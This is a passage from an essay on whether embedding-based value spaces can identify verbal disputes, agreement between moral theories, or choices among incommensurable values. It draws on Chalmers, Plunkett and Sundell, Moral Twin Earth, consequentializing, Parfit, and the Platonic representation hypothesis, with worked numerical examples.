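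The researchers loosened their preregistered rules for excluding participants because they had misread the guidance they were following, and the original rules would have left only 136 people. The result for items hardly changed under any of the rules they tried. Accuracy varied by subject, from 0.75 among items about work to 0.34 among items about attitudes, which are probably the closest to moral opinions. Part of that drop arises because attitude items correlate less with one another, which leaves less to predict. The model also got the sign of the correlation wrong for nearly one pair of items in five, so anyone using it on moral opinions would sometimes mistake opposing opinions for compatible ones.

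Even so, this is an impressive result for a program that reads only the questions. In *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items*, Schoenegger, Greenberg and colleagues (2025) found that both specialised and general AI models beat most laypeople and most academic experts at a similar task.

Pellert and colleagues turned to values and used no human answers for training. They embedded the 57 items of Schwartz's revised questionnaire, which has three items for each of 19 values. The raw embeddings were all too similar to represent opposing values, so the researchers subtracted the average embedding **m** from each item's embedding **y**ᵢ:

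**x**ᵢ = **y**ᵢ − **m**

They then compared the similarities between values with correlations from human answers in 49 countries. The two sets correlated at 0.74 across the 171 pairs of values, so the embeddings accounted for 55 percent of the variation in the human data. A two-dimensional map of the embeddings formed a rough circle, with universalism opposite power and self-direction opposite conformity, as in Schwartz's theory.

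The subtraction needs care. It would turn any two vectors into exact opposites, as with the Kantian and utilitarian steering vectors, and it produces some opposites in any larger set too. The new vectors add up to zero, so

0 = |Σ **x**ᵢ|² = Σ |**x**ᵢ|² + Σ_{i≠j} **x**ᵢ · **x**ⱼ

The first sum on the right is positive, so the second, which runs over all pairs of different items, must be negative. Fifty-seven cake recipes would also contain "opposites" after this treatment. The evidence for Schwartz's circle is that the particular values that ended up opposite each other are largely the ones that people's answers also set apart. (The questionnaire is freely available online, so the models may have seen it in training, along with discussions of the theory.)

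### Why the answers matter

Each of these projects made predictions that could fail. If a model places two items close together but people answer them quite differently, the model is wrong about those people, even if the pairing looks sensible.

Such failures have occurred with psychological questionnaires. Yanitski and Westbury (2026), in *semanticfa*, grouped 50 personality items by the similarity of their wording and compared the groups with those in 874,434 people's answers. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match, openness scored 0.92 and agreeableness only 0.52. They also describe a Japanese study by Kojima and colleagues, in which insomnia and physical symptoms went together in patients' answers but not in the wording of the items, probably because the symptoms share bodily causes that nobody could learn about by comparing the sentences. In *Deep Semantics Analysis for Scale Development*,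 embeddings missed demoralization altogether, though translating the items from Italian may have contributed.

Answers to questionnaires are not a perfectly independent check, because people answer by reading the same words. *What are we really measuring?* argues that answers to different items may correlate because the items share vocabulary, even if they share no psychology. In a review published in Vuorre (2025), *Using large language models to predict relationships among survey scales and items*, Zak Hussain suggested that the model SurveyBot3000 might also pick up on more than meaning, such as how socially desirable an item sounds.

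Psychologists can test whether two measures capture the same trait by comparing how they correlate with outside criteria. Blötner (2025), in *Extending Lawson and Robins' (2021) guideline*, recommends predicting these correlations in advance. For example, if grit and conscientiousness are one trait with two names, they should predict equally well who finishes a degree. Researchers who measure social concepts from text often skip the equivalent step. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026) reviews 17 influential papers of this kind and finds comparatively little of the most informative evidence about what their measures capture.

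### A check for theories of right action

People's moral judgments, the obvious substitute in ethics, would lead to the wrong answer about K and U, the sentences that forbid deceiving a friend on Kantian and utilitarian grounds. If both were items in a questionnaire, people who disapprove of deceiving friends would probably agree with both, and people who don't mind it would reject both, so the answers would be highly correlated. A psychologist could reasonably conclude that the two items measure one attitude. That might be true of the respondents, but Kant and Mill would still disagree about why deception is wrong.

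Public opinion can't decide which ethical theory is correct, since a strict Kantian can reply that most people are too lenient about lying. Survey responses would be much stronger evidence that the item "I finish whatever I begin" has nothing to do with grit, because grit is supposed to be a trait of the people who answer.

Many philosophers test theories against considered judgments, which are the ones they still hold after careful thought. John Rawls described adjusting principles and judgments to each other until they fit, which he called reflective equilibrium. This is a reasonable way to do ethics, but it doesn't supply a fixed criterion for choosing between theories. A utilitarian may give up the judgment that promises to the dead are binding, while a Kantian keeps it and counts it against utilitarianism. Each can end up with a coherent set of views.

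A more promising check is to ask people who hold a theory what it implies, including in cases designed to distinguish two items, as in the test for merging values. Their answers can show that an embedding is wrong. If a space puts a Kantian's "respect" next to a utilitarian's "concern", but the two people give different verdicts on a patient who refuses treatment, they don't mean the same thing. Like SurveyBot3000's test, this check works because the evidence comes from people and not from the distances being tested. But it is evidence about what the two people mean and what their theories imply, not about whether the patient's refusal ought to prevail.

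So the psychological method carries over to half of the problem. It can help us find out whether people are talking about the same thing, which we need to know to identify a verbal dispute.

### Who gets the $400?

Moral Foundations Theory used one label, fairness, for two different ideas, that people should get equal shares and that they should get what they have earned. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023), Mohammad Atari, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues split the fairness foundation into equality and proportionality and wrote separate questionnaire items for each.

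Suppose Ana and Ben finish a job together for $400. Ana worked 30 hours and Ben worked 10. Under equality, they get $200 each. Under proportionality, both earn the same rate, $400 / 40 = $10 an hour, so Ana gets $300 and Ben gets $100. Ben says an even split is fair, and Ana says it isn't.

A value space could help them notice that they are using one word in two senses. Take an invented space with three scales in it:

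- "Fairness" with items about equal shares, at (1, 0)
- "Fairness" with items about pay for work done, at (0.28, 0.96)
- "Desert", at (0, 1)

All three vectors have length 1. The two fairness scales have a cosine of only 0.28, which suggests that they use the same name for different values (jingle). The second fairness scale has a cosine of 0.96 with desert, which suggests that these are different names for nearly the same value (jangle). Someone could show Ana and Ben this result and propose that they talk about "equal shares" and "equal hourly pay" instead of fairness.

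This is close to a procedure that Chalmers recommends for suspected verbal disputes. The two sides stop using the disputed word and try to say what they disagree about without it. If they can't find a disagreement, and the remaining vocabulary is rich enough to express one, the dispute was merely verbal. Chalmers begins with William James's story of a man who walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. People argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. Once they agree that he passes to the north, east, south and west of it but is never behind it, they have nothing left to argue about.

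Ana and Ben can make the same kind of progress by separating the two senses of "fair". Without the word, they agree that $200 each would be an equal split and that $300 for Ana and $100 for Ben would be equal pay per hour. They could stop there if they were only trying to describe the two arrangements, but they still have to divide the money. Ben thinks they should get $200 each, and Ana thinks she should get $300. They can say this without using the word "fair", so their remaining disagreement over $100 isn't a confusion about what the word means.

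They could try dropping "should" as well, but it's hard to see what would replace it. "Ought" and "has reason to" raise the same question, while "would make both of them happier" changes the subject unless they already agree that happiness decides the matter. Chalmers thinks that some concepts are "bedrock", meaning that people can use them to disagree substantively but can't restate the disagreement in more basic terms. The dispute between his Kantian and his consequentialist over what is "right" seems to be of this kind.

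So if two sides use a word differently in the embedding space, there is good reason to try Chalmers's procedure, but someone still has to complete it. The space can suggest replacements for "fair" by finding the phrases that each side uses in similar contexts, but it can't show whether Ana and Ben will still disagree when they use those phrases.

The space may also misrepresent what a particular speaker means. Vermeulen's *Verbal Disputes and the Varieties of Verbalness* explains merely verbal disputes by what speakers mean on the occasion, which can differ from what their words usually mean. An embedding mostly reflects how thousands of other people have used a word. If Ben has an unusual notion of fairness and hasn't explained it, the model will place his sentence as if he meant fairness in the usual sense.

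*Chalmers's Subscript Gambit, the Importance of Topics, and Lack of Control* accepts that the procedure is useful but also objects that it has no theory of topics and assumes we control what our words mean. Both objections apply to a catalogue of values. Its builder can replace "fairness" with two new entries, but needs a reason to think that together they cover what people were arguing about. Equality and proportionality leave out need, for instance, which would matter if Ben had a sick child. People outside the project will also go on saying "fair", and the builder doesn't control what they mean by it.

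### When the word is worth fighting over

People sometimes keep arguing about a word even after they fully understand each other. David Plunkett and Tim Sundell, in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (2013), call this metalinguistic negotiation. The two sides use a word to express different concepts, and they are arguing about which concept it should express.

In one of their examples, one speaker applies the word "torture" to any severe suffering that someone inflicts to punish a person or get information, while another reserves it for pain on the level of organ failure or death. They may agree on exactly what waterboarding does to a prisoner but disagree about whether it is torture, and each may be right in their own sense of the word. But laws forbid torture and almost everyone condemns it, so the choice of sense affects what interrogators may do. Chalmers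 also mentions torture as a case where a question about a word has serious practical consequences.

Ana and Ben have a similar reason to argue over the word "fair". Calling a payment unfair counts against it before anyone has given an argument, while phrases such as "unequal per hour" have less force. Suppose Ben accepts $100 but still insists that the payment wasn't fair. They no longer disagree about how much he should get for this job, but if Plunkett and Sundell are right, they may still have a real disagreement about what "fair" should demand for the next one.

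A common objection is that people in such arguments don't think they are arguing about words. Ana would say she is talking about the money. Plunkett and Sundell reply that speakers often can't say how their own communication works. Their reply seems plausible for "torture" in a legal debate, but less so for Ana and Ben before they have settled the payment. Their disagreement is easy to state without the disputed word.

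The theory implies that relabeling values automatically is risky. A program that finds two distant clusters for "torture" has correctly identified two ways of using the word. But if its designers give the clusters separate names and mark the dispute as resolved, they take away the word both sides wanted, which was the subject of the argument. Merging the clusters would be no better, because the merged meaning would favor whichever side had written more of the text.

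### Moral Twin Earth

A thought experiment by Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons suggests that people can apply a word to very different things and still mean the same thing by it. They adapted it from Hilary Putnam, who imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical structure. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have used the word "water" in the same way, but Putnam argued that they were referring to different liquids. An embedding model trained on each planet's early writings would give both words the same neighbours, so it would not capture this difference.

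In *New Wave Moral Realism Meets Moral Twin Earth* (1991), Horgan and Timmons applied the idea to ethics. They argued against a theory, associated with Richard Boyd, that moral words refer to whatever properties causally regulate our use of them, much as H₂O regulates our use of "water". Suppose that these are the properties described by a consequentialist theory on Earth, but those described by a deontological theory on Moral Twin Earth, where people feel guilt more easily and sympathy less. Both populations use "right" and "wrong" to decide what to do and to judge one another.

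If Boyd's theory is correct, the two populations are talking about different properties, and an argument between them about a lie would be like an argument about "water" between Earth and Twin Earth. Horgan and Timmons think this description is plainly wrong. When a visitor from Moral Twin Earth says the lie was wrong and someone on Earth says it was right, they seem to disagree about the lie. Horgan and Timmons conclude that causal regulation doesn't determine what moral words mean.

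Philosophers have resisted the argument in several ways. David Brink, who defends a form of moral realism, replied that people on both planets intend to pick out whatever features of acts can be justified to others. If so, both populations refer to the same features, and at least one has false beliefs about which acts have those features. Janice Dowell argues that our intuitions about what words mean on the imaginary planet may be poor evidence, since we don't speak its language. Plunkett and Sundell accept that the two populations disagree but deny that disagreement requires a shared meaning, because the populations could be negotiating over which concept should guide action.

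These replies differ about meaning, but Brink's reply and Plunkett and Sundell's both allow for real disagreement between people who use a word differently. On either view, Kantians and utilitarians may apply "right" to different acts because they disagree about what is right, so an embedding that shows this difference doesn't establish that they are talking past each other.

Matching patterns can mislead as well. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) points out that "dragon" and its Portuguese counterpart have nearly the same place in their languages' embeddings, close to the words for serpent and monster, even though dragons don't exist. If words for "right" had the same neighbours in every language, we would learn that people use them alike. We would still need a separate argument that the words refer to a moral fact, or that people who use them alike agree about any particular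 act.

A researcher could learn more from the space by comparing two kinds of words near "wrong". Some describe how people act on a moral judgment, such as "blame", "forbid" and "apologise". Others name the acts people judge, such as "lying" or "eating meat". If two communities share the first kind of neighbour but differ on the second, they are probably using "wrong" for the same purpose and disagreeing about which acts deserve it. If they differ on the first kind too, they may be using the same word with unrelated meanings, as when "right" means the opposite of "left". The researcher would then have to check this guess through interviews, starting with what each community does to someone who tells a lie.

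## Whether a common form shows that the theories agree

Two communities can mean the same thing by "wrong" and still hold rival theories of what is wrong. A value space gives those theories a common form by turning every principle into a list of numbers, but this doesn't by itself show that the theories agree. Before embeddings existed, some philosophers similarly argued that every plausible moral theory is a version of consequentialism, on which an act is right if no available alternative has a better outcome. Their procedure is explicit enough to let us see what a shared form proves.

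### A ban on lying as a ranking of outcomes

*Consequentializing moral theories* (Portmore, 2007) explains how to construct a consequentialist counterpart to a moral theory. Whatever the original theory counts for or against an act, the counterpart counts for or against the act's outcome. The outcome covers everything that would be true if the agent performed the act, including the act itself. For example, if a theory forbids breaking promises, its counterpart ranks outcomes with broken promises lower. An agent who always brings about the highest-ranked outcome will do what the original theory requires.

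To represent the strict Kantian ban on lying, a ranking must place every outcome in which the agent lies below every outcome in which he doesn't, however many people die. A finite penalty for each lie can't do this. Suppose each lie has a penalty of 2 and each death a penalty of 1. If telling a pursuer the truth would let him kill one friend, telling the truth ranks higher than lying, but if it would let him kill three, lying ranks higher. A larger finite penalty only raises the number of deaths at which lying ranks higher.

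It also matters who tells the lie. Suppose Abe can prevent Bert from telling two lies by telling one himself:

| Outcome | Abe's lies | Bert's lies |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 |

A ranking that simply counts lies puts A first, so Abe should lie. The Kantian ban forbids that, so Abe's ranking must put B first. But if Bert were choosing between the same two outcomes, the ban would require him to bring about A. No single ranking can do both. Each agent i needs a separate one, on which outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if

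Lᵢ(x) ≤ Lᵢ(y)

where Lᵢ counts only the lies that i tells. Even this needs a date. If Abe could avoid two lies tomorrow by telling one today, his ranking would recommend today's lie, which the ban forbids, so the count has to cover only the lies he would tell now.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* discusses a similar case about promises and gives a reason for letting the ranking vary, which might otherwise look like a trick. People have a special responsibility for what they do themselves, so Abe can sensibly care more about his own honesty than about Bert's.

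Kant's ban on lying and Mill's principle now have the same form, since each requires the agent to choose the highest-ranked option. They still give opposite answers about whether to lie to the pursuer at the door, so a common form doesn't guarantee even the same verdicts.

### Theories that resist the recipe

Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, argues that the recipe fails for several familiar theories. He defines a consequentialist theory as one whose right acts are always the top options on exactly one complete ranking of possible worlds. He proves that a theory fits this definition if and only if it meets three conditions:

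- Agent neutrality: the same options are right whoever is choosing.
- No moral dilemmas: at least one option is always right.
- Dominance: if x is right and y is wrong in one choice, then y is never right when x is available.

The case of Abe and Bert shows that the ban on lying violates agent neutrality. Jamie Dreier and Portmore still count the ban's counterpart as consequentialist, because they allow rankings that vary with the agent. Brown considers a way to reconcile this with a single good. Two runners both aim at winning, though a different result counts as winning for each, and Abe and Bert might likewise both maximise "the good relative to the agent". But the theory includes no comparison between Abe's outcomes and Bert's, so many combined rankings fit it equally well, and none of them is *the* good. This may not be a problem for someone who never expected a single ranking.

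A theory with absolute bans on both lying and promise-breaking can produce a dilemma. If a man has promised his friend to mislead the pursuer, everything he can do is wrong. But a complete, transitive ranking always has a top option. Dreier replies that theories with such dilemmas are implausible. Martin Peterson, who devised the map of moral principles, would let the ranking run in a circle, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Each option is then wrong because another is better. Brown's definition rules this out because it requires "better than" to be transitive.

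Brown illustrates dominance with a utilitarian who counts an option as right if it provides at least 80 percent of the best available welfare. If the options are worth 100, 80 and 120, the threshold is 96, so 100 is right and 80 is wrong. If the 120 is replaced with a 60, the threshold falls to 80, which makes 80 right even though 100 is still available. A fixed ranking can't reproduce the verdicts in both cases.

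Brown thinks these failures count in favor of consequentialism, because a theory that could accommodate every possible verdict would have no content. The point applies even more strongly to embeddings. An encoder returns a vector for any sentence, so we can't tell whether two principles agree from the fact that both have vectors.

The recipe also works in reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes "Kantianizing" utilitarianism by assuming that an act shows proper respect for humanity if and only if it maximises pleasure over pain. If a shared form were enough for agreement, this would make utilitarians Kantians as easily as the original recipe makes Kantians consequentialists.

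### One theory in two notations?

Dreier holds that if a counterpart matches a theory's verdicts in every possible case, the two are notational variants, just as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature. He says that both versions contain the same "active ingredients", the features that make an act right or wrong, and that these are what matter. He concludes that the distinction between consequentialist and other theories is unimportant.

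Brown raises a worry about this kind of equivalence. If you hire someone to paint your red house blue and he builds a blue replica instead, your house is still red. Similarly, building a consequentialist counterpart to a Kantian theory doesn't make the Kantian theory consequentialist. Brown's solution is to let consequentialists define "the good" as whatever agents ought to maximise. The Kantian theory then has a good of its own, and the counterpart is no longer a separate theory. But "good" no longer means what it did for Mill, who could say what happiness was before asking which acts were right.

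Other philosophers object that the counterpart gets the explanation backwards. Ross thought that breaking a promise is bad only because it is wrong, so its badness can't explain its wrongness. Christopher Howard makes a related objection. In his example, the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. A Kantian says you must not kill the sixth, because of that person's worth. Howard argues that the counterpart explains the prohibition by your preference for keeping your own hands clean.

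A consequentialist can reply that the victim's worth explains why you ought to prefer the outcome in which you don't kill. This is a reasonable defence, but it brings back Kant's reason to explain the ranking, so it doesn't support the view that only the verdicts matter.

Even if Dreier is right, his claim is only about a theory and its own counterpart. Kant and Mill disagree about the pursuer, so neither's theory can be the other's in different notation. Similarly, if one thermometer reads 212 degrees Fahrenheit and another reads 90 degrees Celsius, converting the first reading to 100 degrees Celsius makes the difference easier to see but doesn't remove it.

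### Recording which reasons matter

Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, propose a common format that keeps the reasons. They represent a theory by two things: the properties that matter in each situation, and a weighing relation that specifies which sets of properties outweigh which. Let [K] be the options available in situation K, and let N(x, K) be the set of properties of option x that matter there. The right options are

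R(K) = { x in [K] : N(x, K) ⊵ N(y, K) for every y in [K] }

where ⊵ means "weighs at least as much as". The table applies this to the two cases of lying, with invented welfare figures.

| Option | What matters to a strict Kantian | What matters to a utilitarian |
|---|---|---|
| Be honest with a friend | nothing counts against it | welfare of 7 |
| Deceive a friend | uses the hearer merely as a means | welfare of 4 |
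| Tell the pursuer the truth | nothing counts against it | welfare of 2 |
| Lie to the pursuer | uses the hearer merely as a means | welfare of 9 |

A list of verdicts for the first case would show only that both sides say "be honest". The table also records their reasons, from which one can work out that they will disagree in the case at the door. The two components also separate kinds of disagreement. People who differ only in how they rank honesty and safety treat the same properties as relevant but weigh them differently, whereas the Kantian and the utilitarian disagree about which properties are relevant.

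The format also covers theories that a single ranking can't. Abe and Bert no longer need separate rankings, because "the chooser lies" is true of outcome A when Abe chooses it and false when Bert does. Dietrich and List borrow another example from Amartya Sen, in which a polite guest never takes the biggest slice of cake. The guest may take the medium slice when offered a large, a medium and a small one, but must take the small slice when offered only the medium and the small. A single ranking would have to place the medium slice both level with the small one and below it. The property "biggest slice on offer" explains both verdicts.

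The verdicts don't determine the reasons, however. Dietrich and List show that one set of verdicts will often fit several combinations of properties and weighings, much as several scientific theories may fit the same observations. Someone who regards moral theories as devices for producing verdicts may not care which combination is correct, but Kant and Mill did. A value space trained only on labels such as "acceptable" and "unacceptable" has the same problem, and more labels of that kind won't solve it. Its builders would have to ask people which property decided each case.

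The record is also only as detailed as the properties a researcher enters. A Kantian and a believer who thinks God forbids lying would look identical if the researcher entered "the chooser lies" for both.

### Parfit's mountain

In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit made the more ambitious claim that the best versions of three rival theories support the same principles. He described their defenders as climbing one mountain from different sides. According to his version of Kantianism, we should follow the principles that everyone could rationally choose for everyone to accept. According to T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, we should follow the principles that no one could reasonably reject. According to rule consequentialism, we should follow the principles whose general acceptance would make things go best.

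Parfit argued from the Kantian theory to rule consequentialism roughly as follows. Everyone has an impartial reason to choose the principles that would make things go best. Some people would lose under these principles and so have personal reasons to choose others, but Parfit held that these reasons never make the impartial choice irrational. For any significantly worse set of principles, someone would have a strong reason to refuse it. The best principles are therefore the only ones that everyone could rationally choose.

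This is a much better kind of evidence for agreement than consequentializing, because nobody built the Kantian ranking to copy the rule consequentialist's verdicts. If the argument works, two different questions have the same answer.

Critics have attacked the step in Parfit's argument about personal reasons. Suppose a principle of always saving the larger group would leave a woman in the smaller group to drown. Parfit needs it to be rational for her to choose that principle, though he doesn't need it to be irrational for her to refuse. Someone who thinks the woman's own death gives her a decisive reason against the principle will not reach Parfit's conclusion that the theories agree.

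Scanlon's theory creates another difficulty, because it compares complaints one person at a time. In his example, a technician at a television station is receiving painful electric shocks, and rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast of a football match that millions are watching. Scanlon says we must rescue him, since no viewer has a complaint as serious as his. A rule consequentialist who adds up small pleasures may have to leave him there if the audience is large enough. Parfit urged Scanlon to drop the restriction to individual complaints, but that restriction is one of the main reasons people find the theory attractive. The rule consequentialist could instead change their own view of the best outcome to give priority to people who are badly off.

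In a commentary published with Parfit's text, Susan Wolf doubted that the ethical traditions converge on a single theory. She thought that they express different values, which can conflict, and that unifying them risks losing some of what each got right, such as the Kantian concern for autonomy.

Parfit's convergence also leaves out the historical Kant. A rule about lying that made things go best would surely permit lying to a would-be murderer, which Kant refused to allow. Act utilitarians are left out too, because they would break even an excellent rule whenever that did more good. So the convergence, if it succeeds, is between revised theories. That could still be progress, because people may have good reasons to revise their theories, but it doesn't show that the original theories agreed.

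Even if the theories agreed in their verdicts, they could still disagree about why those verdicts are right. Dietrich and List accept that different theories can reach the same verdicts for different reasons, whether or not Parfit's own example succeeds. How much the agreement would support the shared verdicts depends on how independently the theories reached them. Three surveyors who start from different valleys and get the same height for a mountain are probably right. But if they all adjusted their instruments until the readings matched an old map, their agreement mostly reflects the map. Moral philosophers similarly adjust their theories to fit intuitions, many of which they share.

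### What separately trained models have in common

Artificial neural networks seem to converge in a similar way. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, according to which models represent data in increasingly similar ways as they improve, even when one learns from pictures and another from text. They suggested that the models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If models also converged on the same arrangement of moral ideas, one might conclude that this arrangement reflects a moral reality.

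Even for ordinary subjects, the convergence is weaker than it first appeared. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that large models can score as more similar by chance, because they have more dimensions and more layers to compare. To correct for this, they shuffled the pairing between pictures and texts many times and found the score τ that shuffled data would rarely exceed. They then rescaled the real score s, which has a maximum of 1:

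calibrated score = max( (s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 )

Suppose two small models score 0.40 with a τ of 0.10, and two large ones score 0.60 with a τ of 0.40. Both calibrated scores are 0.33, so the apparent gain from size disappears.

Gröger and colleagues tested 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 pictures with matching texts. Before calibration, a standard measure of overall geometry had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's ability. Calibration cut this to 0.45, but the correlation stayed at about 0.85 for a measure of how many of an item's ten nearest neighbours two models share. The models increasingly agreed on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart they were. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that the pattern of relations also converges on a larger scale, though agreement weakens considerably when the test requires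 more exact distances. Neither result justifies treating a particular cosine between two values as a fact that any good model would discover.

Suppose, though, that every model did put "lying" next to "wrong". Huh and colleagues' own explanation of convergence shows why this would be poor evidence about lying. Under idealised assumptions, contrastive training makes the dot product of two embeddings approach the pointwise mutual information of the things they stand for:

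PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. If "lying" appears in 1 percent of passages, "wrong" in 2 percent, and both in 0.1 percent, the words occur together five times as often as the 0.02 percent expected by chance, and the PMI is log 5, or 1.61. Any two models that learn these frequencies well will tend to place the words close together. PMI doesn't measure whether lying is wrong, so the frequencies and the geometry would be the same even if everyone who wrote those passages were mistaken.

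A moral realist can reply that moral truth may influence what people write. Perhaps people condemn cruelty partly because they can recognise that it's wrong. In that case the geometry does carry some evidence, but only by reflecting human opinion, which we already had. A second model that learned from much the same text adds very little, because its agreement with the first isn't independent confirmation.

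Agreement between vision and language models is stronger evidence, because a model trained only on photographs can't have taken its representation of a dog from text. But a photograph of a man speaking at his front door doesn't show whether he is lying, let alone whether he should. Moral claims have no comparable source of data independent of people's judgments.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this to what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If an animal's brain responds to horses and also to cows on dark nights, correlation alone can't show whether the response represents "horse" or "horse or cow in the dark". Similarly, a direction in a model that tracks the word "wrong" might represent wrongness or what most writers condemn, and the two almost always coincide in the training text.

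In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Akhil Ramidi and Kevin Scharp accept that embeddings from different sources share a structure but reject the claim that it captures fundamental reality. Moral words are among their examples. Many philosophers deny that "good" and "ought" describe the world, and many of those who disagree think goodness depends on more basic facts. Ramidi and Scharp attribute the shared structure to patterns in human experience, which people pass on to their texts, pictures and recordings. They note that the methods for training embeddings may also make them more alike.

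*One Model, Many Morals* traced models' moral reasoning in six languages back to the training data and found little word-for-word overlap. The models weren't simply reciting the same passages, but they could still have absorbed similar ideas from different ones. Yu and colleagues warn that training text dominated by English can bias models toward the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. Models that share this bias would agree with one another because of it.

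Models' moral answers may not be converging. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave models from many companies a survey based on Moral Foundations Theory. Their answers differed from one another's and from those of a representative human sample, and the differences grew with the models' capabilities. The geometry of their representations could still be converging, because models with similar representations may use them differently. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), information about whether an answer was correct carried over between models well enough for a probe to be right 66 percent of the time, but removing the shared information changed at most 5.5 percent of predictions. If moral information behaves the same way, two models could arrange values similarly and still give opposite advice.

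A more informative experiment would train models separately on the writings of societies that had little contact with one another. If the models still put promise-breaking and cruelty near their words for blame, shared text could not be the reason. The agreement could reflect moral truth, or it could reflect the fact that people everywhere depend on one another's promises and suffer from cruelty. Telling these explanations apart would require the writings of creatures who live differently. Darwin imagined such creatures in *The Descent of Man*, where he wrote that if people grew up under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

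## Turning positions in the space into a choice when values are incommensurable

People with different values can understand one another perfectly and still have to decide what to do. For example, the family of an 85-year-old woman who is no longer safe alone in her house might have to choose between keeping her at home with some help and moving her to a care home. A value space might place staying at home further along a direction for autonomy and the care home further along one for wellbeing. To choose based on those positions, the family has to know how much wellbeing would make up for a given loss of autonomy, and there may be no such amount.

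### No common unit

Options can be comparable even when the values at stake are incommensurable, meaning that they have no common unit. On the traditional definition, two options are incomparable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. Some philosophers use "incommensurable" and "incomparable" interchangeably, but an example from geometry shows the difference. As Andersson and Herlitz recount in *Value Incommensurability* (2022), the Pythagoreans found that no ratio of whole numbers relates the side of a square to its diagonal, even though the diagonal is longer. Similarly, if one plan served both the woman's autonomy and her wellbeing better than another, it would be the better plan, even if nobody could say by how much. The comparison becomes difficult when one plan is better for her autonomy and the other is better for her wellbeing.

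As with moral similarity, the answer can depend on the respect in which people compare the options. Andersson and Hsieh (2025) call this respect the covering consideration in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Incommensurable Values*. The care home may be clearly better for the woman's safety but still hard to compare with her own house overall.

### The small-improvement argument

Joseph Raz's example is a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. The argument has four steps:

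1. Neither career is better than the other.
2. A slightly improved legal career, say with higher pay, is better than the original legal career.
3. The improved legal career is still not better than the musical one.
4. So the two original careers are not equally good.

The last step follows because anything better than one of two equally good things is better than both, just as anything heavier than one of two equal weights is heavier than both. Versions of the argument go back to the 1950s, and Ruth Chang named it.

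Critics often doubt that we can know the first and third premises, since one career may be better even if we can't tell. Chang (2025) replies in the workshop draft *Aligning AI with Human Values* that ignorance seems impossible in some cases. A person comparing two cups of tea knows how each tastes to her. She may find neither tastier, even after one is slightly improved. The example works well for tea, but few people know as much about careers they have not yet had.

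### Incomparable, on a par or vague

Raz concluded that the careers are incomparable. The person has good reasons for either and may act on whichever reasons she likes. He also thought that refusing to compare can be part of what makes something valuable. Most people would be indignant if someone offered them money to leave their spouse for a month. Raz held that people who regard a spouse's companionship as exchangeable for money are not capable of that kind of companionship. He rejected the explanation that companionship is worth more than money, because then anyone who took the money would be acting against reason. If Raz is right, giving companionship any weight, however high, would misdescribe it. Chang objects that Raz's account makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in.

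Chang thinks things can be better, worse, equal, or related in a fourth way she calls parity. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative, and their achievements are too different to be equal, but we can still compare them. To show this, she starts with a sculptor who is clearly less creative than Mozart, and therefore comparable with him, then imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, ending with Michelangelo. She argues that a small difference in one respect can't make two comparable things incomparable, so Mozart is comparable with all of them, including Michelangelo. A critic may suspect that the small steps add up to incomparability, just as removing one hair at a time eventually makes a man bald.

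John Broome thinks the word "better" is vague in such cases. In a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's book, he discusses Sartre's student in occupied France, who could stay with his mother or leave to join the Free French in Britain. Broome imagines a series of versions of leaving, from an easy crossing to one that will almost certainly fail. Leaving is definitely better if the crossing is easy, and staying is definitely better if it will almost certainly fail. In between, it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that leaving is better. Raz and Chang need a stronger claim, that there is a zone where it is definitely false that either option is better and definitely false that they are equal.

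Broome used to rule out that zone with a "collapsing principle". It holds that if X is definitely not better than Y, but it isn't definite that Y is not better than X, then Y is definitely better than X. He now accepts a counterexample from Luke Elson, who prefers large countries for his holidays but doesn't otherwise care about size. Ireland is definitely not large, and France is a borderline case. The principle implies that France is definitely the better destination, but that could only be true if France were definitely large.

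Broome also argues that leaving should come steadily closer to being better than staying as the crossing gets safer. Vagueness explains this, because more and more ways of making "better" precise would favour leaving. In a zone where leaving was definitely not better, that gradual change would stop. Broome presents this as evidence, not proof.

Chang objects that people may settle a vague case by stipulation. If it is unclear whether a vehicle counts as a bus, they can pick a definition, even by tossing a coin, but nobody should choose between two definitions of "the child's best interests" that way when choosing a foster home. The objection shows that a borderline case can matter a great deal, but a word can be vague even when it would be wrong to settle its meaning carelessly.

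### What coordinates add

Suppose the family's two plans have these scores out of ten:

| Plan | Autonomy | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| A: stay at home | 8 | 3 |
| B: move to the care home | 4 | 8 |

If w is the weight on autonomy and 1 − w the weight on wellbeing, the totals are

A = 8w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 5w

B = 4w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 4w

With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, staying at home scores 6.0 and the care home scores 5.6. With equal weights, the care home scores 6.0 and staying at home scores 5.5. The two options tie when the first weight, w, is 5/9, or about 0.56.

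Now suppose that every weight on autonomy from 0.5 to 0.6 is admissible, meaning that a reasonable person could adopt it. Neither plan wins under all of these weights. A stairlift would raise the scores for staying at home from (8, 3) to (8.5, 3), which is an improvement under every admissible weight. But with equal weights the care home still wins, by 6.0 to 5.75, so the stairlift doesn't settle the choice. An improvement that raised the autonomy score above 9 would settle it, because staying at home would then win throughout the range.

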